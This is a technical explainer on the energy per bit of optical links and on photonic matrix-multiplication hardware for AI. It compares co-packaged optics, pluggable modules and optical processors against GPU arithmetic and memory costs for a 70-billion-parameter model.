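Sending data faster takes more energy per bit, even between two dies in one package. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, describe a Microsoft link that used 0.25 pJ per bit at 20 Gb/s and 0.33 pJ at 24 Gb/s. The higher speed needed 0.75 volts instead of 0.65, and both the square of the voltage and the energy per bit rose by about a third.

Single-mode glass fibre loses less than 0.3 dB per kilometre, so at least 93% of the light remains after a kilometre. Connectors usually lose more light than the glass does.

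### From laser to amplifier

In the most common design for new AI hardware, a laser shines steadily into a waveguide, a strip of silicon that guides light across a chip. A microring, which is a loop of silicon about 16 micrometres across, sits beside the waveguide. If the light's wavelength fits a whole number of times around the loop, the ring removes most of the light from the waveguide. A small voltage changes which wavelength fits, so the electronics can let the light pass for one bit value and block it for the other. Several rings tuned to different wavelengths can share a waveguide and a fibre.

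At the receiving end, a photodiode turns the light into a weak current. An amplifier turns the current into a voltage, and further circuits convert that voltage into bits.

A ring's wavelength shifts as its temperature changes, by 80 picometres per degree in *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The ring in *400-Gbps/λ Ultrafast Silicon Microring Modulator for Scalable Optical Compute Interconnects* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a resonance 880 picometres wide, so at that rate, warming by 11 degrees would move it by its full width. Each ring therefore has a small heater that holds its wavelength steady. The industry specification for optics beside a chip covers 15 to 85°C. At the heater efficiency that Hu and colleagues measured, keeping a ring at 85°C when its surroundings are at 50°C takes about 34 milliwatts (mW).

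For a link with 64 Gb/s lanes, Hu and colleagues cite 81 mW for the transmitter's electronics and 5 mW for the laser. The next table gives the link's estimated energy, assuming that the 5 mW is the laser's light output and that the laser turns 20% of its electricity into light.

| Part of the link | pJ per bit |
|---|---|
| Laser, 25 mW of electricity | 0.4 |
| Driver, bias and amplifier circuits in the transmitter | 1.3 |
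| Switching the ring itself | 0.001 |
| Ring heater | 0.5 |
| Receiver, assumed equal to the transmitter | 2.2 |
| Electrical links to the processor at each end | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **5.0** |

Kohli and Teissier report that the transmitter and receiver use roughly equal amounts of energy, and the receiver's figure is based on that split. They also list a product from the start-up Ayar Labs at under 5 pJ per bit in total, so the estimate is about right. Switching the ring uses almost no energy, and most of the energy goes to the electronics around it.

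Efficiency matters more for micro-LEDs, which some companies use instead of lasers, because they convert only about 1.2% of their electricity into light. Producing 5 mW of light with them would take 6.5 pJ per bit at the same data rate.

### Pluggable modules and co-packaged optics

Most optical links in data centres use pluggable modules at the front of a server or switch. The electrical signal crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of copper to reach the module, where a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans it up. The DSP uses about half the module's power, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). Linear pluggable modules omit the DSP and rely on the circuits in the switch or GPU instead. Co-packaged optics move the optical parts into the same package as the chip, which shortens the copper to a few centimetres or less.

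The table gives two sets of estimates in pJ per bit, both including the energy used by the electrical circuits in the chips at each end. The second set comes from *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* by Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), who work for Lightmatter, which sells optics that sit directly under the processor.

| Type of link | Kohli and Teissier | Bernadskiy and colleagues |
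|---|---|---|
| Copper cable, up to about 1 m | 5 | 5 |
| Pluggable module with a DSP | 13.5 | 21 |
| Linear pluggable module | 10 | 13 |
| Co-packaged optics | 8 | 12 |
| Lightmatter's stacked optics | – | 4.3 |

Measurements by Meta support the higher figure for pluggable modules. Patel and colleagues report that a module carrying 800 Gb/s drew about 15 W, or 19 pJ per bit, while the optics and laser in a Broadcom co-packaged switch drew 5.4 W for the same bandwidth, or 6.8 pJ per bit. Neither figure includes the circuits in the switch chip. Broadcom took part in the study.

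The two estimates for co-packaged optics differ only in the energy for those chip circuits. Kohli and Teissier allow about 1.3 pJ, while Bernadskiy and colleagues allow 5 pJ because they expect the wires to fan out across a large package and lose much of the signal. NVIDIA puts the loss in its co-packaged switches at about 4 dB instead of 22 dB, which favours the lower estimate.

Some engineers doubt that co-packaging is worth the trouble. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) reports the view of Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the switch maker Arista, that linear pluggable modules are about as efficient as co-packaged optics for the current generation. They are also much easier to replace when they fail. Bernadskiy and colleagues' figures of 13 and 12 pJ support the efficiency claim. However, linear modules depend on a long copper path that may lose too much signal at 400 Gb/s per lane.

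At ISSCC, the main annual conference on chip circuits, NVIDIA presented a different design in February 2026 that sends eight wavelengths through a fibre at only 32 Gb/s each. A ninth wavelength carries a clock signal, so the receiver does not have to work out the timing from the data. Slower lanes need simpler electronics, and the electronics use most of the energy. Broadcom showed an engine with 64 lanes of about 100 Gb/s. Marvell's module, designed for links between buildings, used 3.72 pJ per bit over 40 kilometres of fibre, but that figure excludes the optical components.

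### What is shipping in late 2026

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* reports that NVIDIA's co-packaged Ethernet switch is now in volume production. NVIDIA claims the switch uses a fifth of the power of pluggable links. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the cloud company Lambda has connected more than 10,000 of these GPUs in Quebec with NVIDIA's co-packaged switches. Broadcom is shipping its 51.2-terabit-per-second switch in limited quantities, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

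These switches connect racks to each other. Inside a rack, NVIDIA's GPUs still exchange data over copper, and Patel and colleagues expected that to continue into 2027 and 2028. Pluggable optics would use too much power there, since NVIDIA said in 2024 that they would have added 20 kW to a 120 kW rack.

Co-packaged switches save little of a data centre's total power because networking uses only about 9% of a large GPU cluster's power, by Patel and colleagues' estimate. The switches cut network power by 23%, which saves 2% of the total. They also have enough ports to remove a layer of switches in some networks, which raises the total saving to 4%.

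### The lowest laboratory figures

Several experiments report less than 1 pJ per bit, but each counts only part of a link.

| Experiment | pJ per bit | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microring by Hu and colleagues (2025) | 0.001 | Laser, heater, receiver and nearly all electronics |
| Microring link by Daudlin and colleagues (2025) | 0.3 | Electrical links to the processors |
| Transmitter by Kawahara and colleagues (2025) | 0.78 | Laser and receiver |
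| Directly switched lasers, 108 Gb/s per lane (2025) | 0.9 | Circuits in the processors |
| Micro-LEDs, 3.3 Gb/s per lane (2025) | about 1 | Losses in the fibre |

The third row comes from *High-efficiency compact optical transmitter* (Kawahara, Tsuchizawa and colleagues, 2025), whose "total bit energy" covers the modulator and its driver. Kohli and Teissier cite the other results, except Hu's.

Adding the missing parts raises the figures considerably. Kohli and Teissier expect the directly switched lasers to need about 2 pJ per bit with the processor circuits included. A separate micro-LED system built by Microsoft used 3.6 pJ per bit when the light passed through real fibre. The Daudlin link might reach a total of 0.5 to 0.6 pJ per bit, but it runs each lane at only 10 Gb/s and so needs a laser source with many wavelengths.

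### Splitting the reference model

When each GPU holds complete layers, passing activations between GPUs takes only microjoules per token, as it does between Cerebras wafers. Splitting every layer across the GPUs makes decoding faster but sends much more data between them. Each GPU computes part of every sum, so in each layer the GPUs have to add their partial results and share the totals after attention, and again after the block that processes each token separately. With *N* GPUs, each exchange sends 2(*N* − 1) lists of 8,192 16-bit numbers. Over 80 layers, eight GPUs send 294 million bits per token, and each bit crosses two links because it passes through a switch. The next table gives the energy in millijoules (mJ).

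| Link | Eight GPUs (mJ per token) | 72 GPUs (mJ per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, 5 pJ per bit | 2.9 | 30 |
| Pluggable optics, 21 pJ per bit | 12 | 125 |
| Co-packaged optics, 8 pJ per bit | 4.7 | 48 |
| Future optics, 1 pJ per bit | 0.6 | 6 |

HBM access and arithmetic take 600 mJ per token at a batch size of 32, so even pluggable optics would add only 2% with eight GPUs. Replacing pluggable optics with co-packaged optics would save about 1%, while replacing copper with co-packaged optics would use slightly more energy. The links account for a larger share of the energy in prefill, where memory and arithmetic together take only about 86 mJ per token for a 1,000-token prompt. Moving from pluggable to co-packaged optics would save about 8% there.

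These figures assume that a link uses energy only when it carries data. But the laser and heaters in an optical link run continuously, and fast electrical links also draw power between messages unless the chip puts them to sleep. Bernadskiy and colleagues calculate that links with a capacity of 14.4 terabits a second would draw 72 W per GPU at 5 pJ per bit. If eight GPUs drew that all the time while producing 97 tokens a second, as in Yang and Armour's test, the links would use 5.9 J per token, about 2,000 times the copper figure above. That is an upper limit, but it suggests that reducing idle power could save more than reducing the energy per bit.

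The main benefit of light is that it can carry data farther than copper. Copper limits a tightly connected group of GPUs to one or two racks, while optics could connect hundreds of GPU packages across several. In Bernadskiy and colleagues' simulations of training a large mixture-of-experts model, Lightmatter's optics cut training time by a factor of 2.7. Communication delays can also matter a lot in decode. When Golden and colleagues modelled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Groq's chips were among the best systems for speed and energy only when they assumed communication took no time.

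### Memory at the end of a fibre

Hu and colleagues also propose using optical links to connect processors to memory pools, which are racks of DRAM that many processors share. Operators could then add memory without fitting more HBM around each GPU, and a GPU could use the shared memory only when it needed extra capacity.

Optical connections can reduce only the energy used to move data between chips. Karfakis and colleagues estimate that reading LPDDR5X through a switch takes 24.0 pJ per bit, of which the link and switch use 10.5 pJ. Replacing them with an optical connection that used 1 pJ per bit would lower the total to 14.5 pJ, close to the figure for HBM on the same GPU. Reading the reference model's weights once would then take 16 J instead of 27 J, compared with 15 J from HBM. Even if the connection used no energy, the DRAM and the GPU's own circuits would still use 13.5 pJ per bit.

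Bandwidth is a harder limit. A Blackwell GPU can receive 900 GB a second over its copper links to other GPUs. At that speed, reading 140 GB of weights for each token would take 156 milliseconds, compared with 21 milliseconds from the HBM of two H100s. Memory pools therefore suit data that the GPU rarely reads.

For example, the KV cache of a paused 128,000-token conversation takes up 42 GB. Fetching it once from the LPDDR5X pool takes about 8 J, while recomputing it from the prompt would take about 9,000 J in arithmetic alone. Most of the saving comes from storing the cache, and replacing the link and switch with optical ones would save at most another 3.5 J.

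## Multiplying matrices with light

The modulators and detectors in an optical link can also do arithmetic. A modulator that lets half the light through multiplies the signal by 0.5, and a detector that receives several beams at once adds them. Optical processors arrange these parts to multiply a whole matrix by a list of inputs as light passes through once.

### One interferometer with numbers

The simplest optical multiplier is a pair of modulators in a row, which Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LightMat-HP*, built from commercial parts. Each modulator is a Mach–Zehnder interferometer. It splits a beam into two equal arms, delays the light in one of them, and joins the arms again. If the two waves arrive in step, all the light comes out. If they arrive half a wavelength apart, they cancel. In between, the fraction of the power that gets through is

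*T* = cos²(Δθ/2)

where Δθ is the phase difference between the arms, with 360 degrees for a full wavelength. A voltage sets Δθ.

The two-input layer's first output is 2 × 5 + 1 × 6. In this example, full brightness represents an input of 10 and full transmission represents a weight of 4. The first modulators encode the inputs 5 and 6 as beams with 0.5 and 0.6 of full power. The weight 2 needs a transmission of 0.5, which requires a phase difference of 90 degrees, and the weight 1 needs 0.25, which requires 120 degrees. The beams leave with 0.25 and 0.15 of full power. If they have different wavelengths, they do not interfere, so a detector measures their sum, 0.40. Full power represents 10 × 4 = 40, so the output is 0.40 × 40 = 16.

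A phase error of only one degree in the 90-degree setting changes the transmission from 0.5 to 0.491, a difference of more than two steps of an 8-bit weight.

### A mesh of interferometers

An interferometer with two inputs and two outputs can mix two light waves. A mesh of them represents each number by a wave's amplitude, whose square is its power. An amplitude can be negative, because shifting a wave by half a wavelength reverses its sign. If the inputs are *a* and *b*, an interferometer set to an angle φ produces

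*a* cos φ + *b* sin φ and *b* cos φ − *a* sin φ

This is a rotation. Multiplying by any matrix is the same as a rotation, then a separate scaling of each number, then another rotation. Two interferometers with two modulators between them can therefore multiply by the whole 2 × 2 table of weights (2 and 1 in the top row, 3 and 4 in the bottom row).

| Stage | Upper path | Lower path |
|---|---|---|
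| Inputs | 5 | 6 |
| After an interferometer at 49.1 degrees | 7.81 | 0.15 |
| After scaling by 5.40 and 0.93 | 42.15 | 0.14 |
| After an interferometer at −67.5 degrees | 16 | 39 |

The interferometers only redistribute power, so the squares of 7.81 and 0.15 add up to 61, as do the squares of 5 and 6. Modulators can't amplify, so a real chip would scale by 1 and 0.17 and multiply the results by 5.40 afterwards.

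For *N* inputs and outputs, a mesh needs about *N*² interferometers and modulators, or 67 million for one of the reference model's 8,192-wide matrices. Light also passes through up to 2*N* interferometers in sequence. If each one loses 0.1 decibels, about 5% of the light on the longest path reaches the end with 64 inputs, and less than a hundred-thousandth does with 256.

### A bank of wavelength filters

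Microrings can store weights in less space. Each input travels on its own wavelength, and all the wavelengths share one waveguide. Each output has a copy of that waveguide with a row of rings beside it, one for each wavelength. A ring tuned exactly to its wavelength removes nearly all of that light, and a slightly detuned ring removes less, so the detuning sets the weight. A detector then adds up the light the rings removed.

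If the inputs are 5 and 6 microwatts and the rings remove 50% and 25% of the light, the detector receives 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 microwatts. Removing all the light corresponds to a weight of 4, so the two weights are 2 and 1, and the result is 4 × 4 = 16. For negative weights, a second detector measures the light left in the waveguide, and the circuit subtracts one current from the other.

*Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes rings as compact but sensitive to temperature, and interferometer arrays as flexible but large. In a ring like those in optical links, one degree of warming can change a weight of 0.5 to 0.42 or 0.60, depending on which side of the resonance the ring is on.

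### A detector that multiplies

Meshes and filter banks both need a physical component for every weight. Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication*, proposed sending the weights as light too and letting the detectors multiply. A half-silvered mirror combines an input wave of amplitude *x* with a weight wave of amplitude *w* and produces two beams, with amplitudes (*x* + *w*)/√2 and (*x* − *w*)/√2. A detector on each beam measures its power, the square of its amplitude. The difference between the two is

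(*x* + *w*)²/2 − (*x* − *w*)²/2 = 2*xw*

For the input 5 and the weight 2, this is (49 − 9)/2 = 20. The next pair of pulses carries 6 and 1 and gives (49 − 25)/2 = 12. The detectors store the charge from both pairs, so the total is 32, twice the correct answer of 16. A circuit reads out the charge only once, after the last pulse.

A layer with *N* inputs and *N* outputs sends *N* input pulses, and the optics copy each one to *N* detector pairs. Each pair also receives its own stream of *N* weights. The optics perform *N*² MACs with one modulator for the inputs and *N* for the weights. But the weight modulators must still produce *N*² pulses, so the energy for generating the weights grows as fast as the number of MACs. Hamerly and colleagues address this by copying each weight pulse and applying it to many input lists at once, the optical equivalent of a batch.

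### Why conversion energy falls with size

In all these designs, electronics convert numbers to light at the edge of the matrix and back again at the other side. If the weights stay in place, multiplying an *N* × *N* matrix by one list of inputs takes *N* conversions in, *N* conversions out and *N*² MACs. The energy per MAC is

*E* = (*E*in + *E*out) / *N* + *E*light

where *E*in covers reading one input from memory and turning it into light, *E*out covers detecting one output and storing it, and *E*light is the light itself. Digital circuits spend roughly the same energy on every MAC, however large the matrix is.

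In *Optical Transformers*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023) estimated the energy used at each step from existing components. Reading an 8-bit input from SRAM takes 2.4 pJ, and converting it in a DAC takes 10 pJ. For each output, the amplifier takes 2.4 pJ, the ADC 3.2 pJ and the write to SRAM 2.4 pJ. The total is about 20.4 pJ for each input and output pair.

| Matrix size | Conversion and SRAM energy per MAC (pJ) |
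|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.32 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.080 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.020 |
| 8,192 × 8,192 | 0.0025 |

An 8-bit MAC on an H100 takes about 0.17 pJ, so optics would need a matrix of at least 120 × 120 to use less energy. *Scaling Up Silicon Photonic-based Accelerators* (Al-Qadasi, Chrostowski and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 0.01 to 0.1 pJ per MAC for digital accelerators in the latest processes of the time, which raises the break-even point to between 200 and 2,000 inputs. Those digital accelerators run at only a few hundred megahertz, while optical ones can run at tens of gigahertz.

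The formula holds only if the weights stay in place. Loading an 8-bit weight from HBM takes 93 pJ on an H100, and converting it takes another 10 pJ. An optical core would have to use each weight about 600 times to bring this energy per use below that of an H100's arithmetic, and about 40,000 times to bring it down to the 0.0025 pJ in the last row of the table.

### Light and precision

Light arrives as individual photons, whose number varies randomly. If a detector receives *n* photons on average, the count typically varies by about √*n*, so the signal is √*n* times as large as the noise. Telling 2^*b* levels apart therefore takes about 4^*b* photons per output, or four times as many for each extra bit. For 8 bits, that is 65,536 photons, or about 0.01 pJ.

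Each output needs the same number of photons whatever the matrix size, so a larger matrix needs less light per MAC. Anderson and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of small language models, where the photons needed per MAC fell almost in inverse proportion to the model's width. Hamerly and colleagues simulated a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 1,000 numbers in each inner layer. It worked with 0.5 to 1 photon per MAC, or 50 to 100 billionths of a picojoule. This is a lower bound that assumes perfect detectors, and they expected the electronics to use a few picojoules per output in practice.

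In real systems, other kinds of noise and distortion limit precision before photon noise does. Gong and colleagues multiplied 200 random pairs of numbers at each of several bit widths on their two-modulator prototype. The average error was 0.61 for 3-bit numbers and 172 for 7-bit numbers. The largest possible products are 49 and 16,129, so the error stayed close to 1% of the full range, and adding bits to the inputs did not make the answers more precise.

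In tests, the prototype multiplied accurately with numbers of up to 5 bits. For more precision, the system splits numbers into short pieces, multiplies the pieces optically and adds the products digitally, which kept errors in dot products below 1%. As with the 4-bit slices in SRAM arrays, the added precision requires more conversions.

Negative numbers also add conversions if a device can represent only positive ones. Anderson and colleagues' equipment must split a product of two signed matrices into four products of positive ones.

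### Experiments

Anderson and colleagues tested about 10,000 dot products from a small language model on optical hardware. A phone display shone the inputs onto a liquid-crystal panel that held the weights, and a camera recorded the result. The errors were small enough that a simulated model with the same errors predicted text almost as well as one without them. The paper's energy figures come from a calculation, since the equipment computed only one dot product at a time.

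Later experiments used larger and faster hardware. The table lists their efficiency and what each figure counts.

| System | Matrix | Accuracy | TOPS/W | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE (Lightelligence, 2025) | 64 × 64 | 7.61 bits | 4.21 | Everything except the laser |
| PACE | 64 × 64 | 7.61 bits | 2.38 | Laser included |
| Lightmatter's processor (2025) | Four of 128 × 128 | 97.8% of the 32-bit score on CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | Electrical and optical power |
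| Taichi (2024) | – | – | 160 | The chip alone |
| Microsoft's analog optical computer (2025) | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | 500 | Projection for a much larger machine |
| Heidelberg processor (2026) | 9 × 3 | 72.0% on CIFAR-10 | 0.022 | Projected power of the whole system |
| Homodyne processor (2026) | 256 × 100 | 6 bits | 330 | Apparently not memory |

For comparison, an H100 peaks at 2.8 TOPS/W with 8-bit numbers.

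*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) presents PACE, which joins a photonic chip with more than 16,000 components to a 28-nanometre control chip. One matrix multiplication takes 3 nanoseconds. Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, report that PACE solved certain optimization problems about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs. Solving these problems takes many small multiplications in sequence and benefits from some noise, which PACE adds on purpose. Two efficiency figures in *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (Foradori, Auslender and colleagues, 2026) imply that the laser takes 43% of the power, so light uses substantial energy on a real chip even though the photon limit is tiny.

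Ahmed and colleagues at Lightmatter published their processor in the same issue of *Nature*. It performs 65.5 trillion operations a second using 78 W of electrical and 1.6 W of optical power, and it runs ordinary networks, including the image network ResNet and the language model BERT. Groups of numbers share a power-of-two scale factor, which helps them fit the converters' limited range. The four cores together hold 65,536 weights, so the speed is consistent with one operation per MAC at a 1 GHz clock or two per MAC at 500 MHz. Each MAC therefore takes 1.2 pJ in the first case or 2.4 pJ in the second, compared with 0.7 pJ on an H100 at its 8-bit peak.

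Physics World reports that both teams made their chips with standard manufacturing processes, which should make larger-scale production easier. But in *A New Kind of Computer*, Lightmatter presents its processor as research and says it is now committed to connecting chips.

Foradori and colleagues list Taichi's 160 TOPS/W as an on-chip efficiency. Such a figure can leave out substantial power use, such as that of PACE's laser or the 78 W used by Lightmatter's electronics.

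### Microsoft's analog optical computer

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer built at Microsoft that avoids most conversions between analog and digital signals. Sixteen tiny LEDs shine on liquid-crystal panels that hold 256 weights, and 16 detectors add the results. Analog circuits apply the network's nonlinear function and drive the LEDs again, so the signal goes round the loop about every 20 nanoseconds without becoming digital. Only the final state passes through an analog-to-digital converter.

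The machine runs equilibrium models, which apply the same weights repeatedly until the output stops changing. Converging to a stable answer also corrects some of the noise. On two sets of small images, the hardware chose the same label as its digital simulation in 99.8% of cases. It ran a model with 4,096 weights by using 16 sets of weights in turn.

The 500 TOPS/W figure is an estimate for 25 modules holding 100 million weights and drawing 800 W. Kalinin and colleagues compare it with 4.5 TOPS/W for the latest GPUs, which gives a 110-fold advantage. But the equilibrium models needed about nine passes through the weights for each input. If an ordinary network could do the same task in one pass, the advantage would be closer to 12-fold. The prototype averaged its output over 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise, although the answer settled within 0.18 microseconds.

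### Systems from 2026

In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) packaged a small optical processor in a standard server rack unit and connected it to PyTorch, a common programming framework for neural networks. A single multiplication had an error of 19.4%. Averaging four repeats reduced this to 10.9%, but further averaging could not reduce it below about 3% because the chip does not set its weights perfectly. The processor recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits but only 72.0% of a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 photographs. IBM and Micron's flash array scored 95.96% on CIFAR-10 with a different network.

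The processor's 0.022 TOPS/W corresponds to 93 pJ per MAC, most of it used by converters and amplifiers. It has a combined 12 inputs and outputs for only 27 weights, and a larger core would spread the energy of each input and output over more weights. If each input or output kept using the same energy, a 32 × 32 core would need about 13 pJ per MAC, and the core would have to be about 590 × 590 to match an H100's peak 8-bit efficiency. Meyer and colleagues expect larger cores to be more efficient, but the largest comparable crossbar they cite is 32 × 32. Running the core faster helps only up to a point, because ADCs use more energy per conversion at high speeds.

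*LightIN*, a programmable mesh of 40 small optical units, has a similar size problem. It reports 1.875 pJ per MAC for 4 × 4 matrices, at just over 6 bits of precision.

A much larger system uses Hamerly's method of multiplying in the detectors. In *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) put 256 × 256 detector units, each smaller than 0.0064 square millimetres, on one chip. They report 7-bit accuracy over 8 × 8 channels and 6-bit accuracy over 256 × 100, with up to 128 billion pulses a second on each channel. At 330 TOPS/W, a MAC takes about 0.006 pJ. They also tested the system on a Qwen language model with half a billion weights, and it generated accurate tokens.

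### The weights still come from memory

The homodyne processor shows why critics doubt that fast optical arithmetic will save much energy. Inputs and weights enter as pulses, and each weight pulse reaches 100 detectors. If the weight comes from HBM, fetching it adds 0.93 pJ per MAC, about 150 times the energy of the optical multiplication. Even reading it from on-chip SRAM adds 0.03 to 0.13 pJ per MAC. At 120 billion pulses a second, 256 weight channels need 31 TB of 8-bit weights a second, about as much as the HBM of nine H100s can deliver.

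That calculation assumes 100 input lists at a time. With one user, 99 of every 100 detectors are unused. Optical arithmetic has the same maximum energy saving as SRAM arrays that reload their weights. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, the reference case's energy per token would fall by less than 1%, or by about 12% at a batch size of 32.

As with SRAM arrays, the potential savings are larger during prefill. With a 1,000-token prompt and 8-bit weights, replacing the GPU's arithmetic with an optical multiplier at 0.006 pJ per MAC would make the system up to 2.7 times as efficient. This estimate excludes the energy used by the SRAM reads that feed the modulators.

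Gong and colleagues say photonic processors need electronic storage and converters partly because optical memory is not yet mature. Zhou and Dong (2026), in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, describe a choice between scaling up optical multipliers and building networks that stay optical from end to end. The end-to-end approach could avoid conversions between layers, but it would still need memory for the weights.

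### Keeping the weights in the optics

Anderson and colleagues assume that the weights stay in place. They project that optics would be more than 100 times as efficient as an A100 for models with about 500 billion weights, and more than 8,000 times as efficient for models with 4 quadrillion. The larger size is about 57,000 times that of the reference model. They also assume that off-chip memory uses 1 pJ per bit, about a twelfth of the H100's figure, but this matters only when the weights do not fit.

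Each layer of Llama 3 70B, the reference model, sends about 53,000 numbers into its weight matrices and takes about 84,000 out. Based on their component figures, converting these numbers for all 80 layers would take about 0.1 millijoules per token, compared with 12 millijoules for 8-bit arithmetic on an H100. This supports the hundredfold projection for the arithmetic.

Attention does not fit this scheme, just as it does not fit analog memory arrays. Reading a 4,000-token KV cache from HBM would still take 0.12 J, over 1,000 times the energy used by the weight layers. Converting the 655 million cached numbers into light would add about 7 mJ at 10 pJ each, for a total of about 0.13 J per token. This is close to the estimate for flash arrays with their weights in place.

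This total leaves out the power needed to hold the weights. The usual silicon phase shifter is a heater that often draws milliwatts for as long as it holds its setting (Dushaq, Tamalampudi and colleagues, 2026, *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials*). Liquid-crystal panels need much less. Anderson and colleagues give two figures, 5.6 microwatts per weight in one place and 0.2 microwatts per weight (2 W for ten million weights) in another.

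The last column of the table shows how many tokens per second the machine must generate to use no more than 0.60 J per token, after allowing 0.12 J for the KV cache. The GPU uses 0.60 J per token at a batch size of 32.

| How the machine holds 70 billion weights | Power per weight | Total power | Tokens per second needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters | 1 mW | 70 MW | 146 million |
| Microsoft's projected modules | 8 µW | 560 kW | 1.2 million |
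| Liquid crystal, higher figure | 5.6 µW | 390 kW | 820,000 |
| Liquid crystal, lower figure | 0.2 µW | 14 kW | 29,000 |

The Microsoft row includes the modules' light sources and electronics, while the others count only the weights. The GPU figure leaves out static power, so the real thresholds would be somewhat lower. Even so, only the lowest threshold is plausible for a server, at about 600 users each receiving 50 tokens a second. For a single user at 1,000 tokens a second, the same panels would use 14 J per token, slightly more than reading the weights from HBM.

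Model size is also an obstacle. The reference model would fill 7,000 panels of ten million weights each, or at least 17,500 of Microsoft's modules, which hold 4 million. Anderson and colleagues also consider machines with too few panels to hold the whole model, which must load it one part at a time. Larger batches can spread the energy of loading each part over more inputs, but the machine must convert the inputs again for every part, so the advantage shrinks as the number of parts grows.

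### Broadcasting the weights

*Delocalized Photonic Deep Learning on the Internet's Edge* (Dixon, 2022) describes Netcast, a system in which distant servers store the weights of popular models and periodically broadcast them as light over fibre, on many wavelengths. A phone or sensor modulates the arriving light with its own inputs, and its detectors add the products. The device needs no memory for the weights, and experiments with a silicon photonic transceiver showed large energy savings at the device.

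The server still fetches every weight. For the reference model with 8-bit weights, each pass takes 6.5 J to read the weights from HBM and about 0.7 J to convert them. If 100 devices used the same broadcast, each one's share would be 0.07 J per token, just as a GPU divides the energy of reading weights across a batch of 100. The devices would all have to run the same model at the same time, and each would receive less than 1% of the server's light.

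*Netcast* (2022) calculates that interference between neighbouring wavelengths and pulses limits the data rate to roughly that of a high-end GPU's HBM, and that reaching this rate requires the whole standard band for long-distance fibre. At the H100's 3.35 TB a second, sending the reference model's 70 GB of weights once takes 21 milliseconds, so each device could generate at most 48 tokens a second. Each device would also need 1.3 GB of its own memory for a 4,000-token KV cache. Netcast is therefore better suited to small models on devices with little memory than to the reference model.

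### Optical memory cells

Cells that hold a weight without power would eliminate the energy spent on holding it. Some researchers place a phase-change alloy on a waveguide, where its crystalline and glassy states affect the light differently. Dushaq and colleagues report that these cells store only a few levels, wear out from repeated heating, and absorb some light even when they should not. The absorption adds up when light passes many cells.

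One proposed alternative is a ferroionic material, a crystal a few atomic layers thick in which voltage pulses move copper ions. The ions can settle in many intermediate positions, which could store many weight levels. Researchers have used the material to shift the resonance of a silicon microring to several lasting settings without adding optical loss. But defects vary from flake to flake, which causes errors in the stored weights, and the most stable settings are the slowest to write. Like flash, the material would therefore suit a model's weights but not its KV cache.

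Foradori and colleagues add that a cell that needs no power to hold its value still needs energy for writing, addressing and readout. The cells are also large. A microring 16 micrometres across takes up at least 256 square micrometres, so an 800 mm² chip has room for about 3 million of them. The reference model's weights would fill 22,400 such chips, compared with 18 flash chips as dense as IBM and Micron's prototype.
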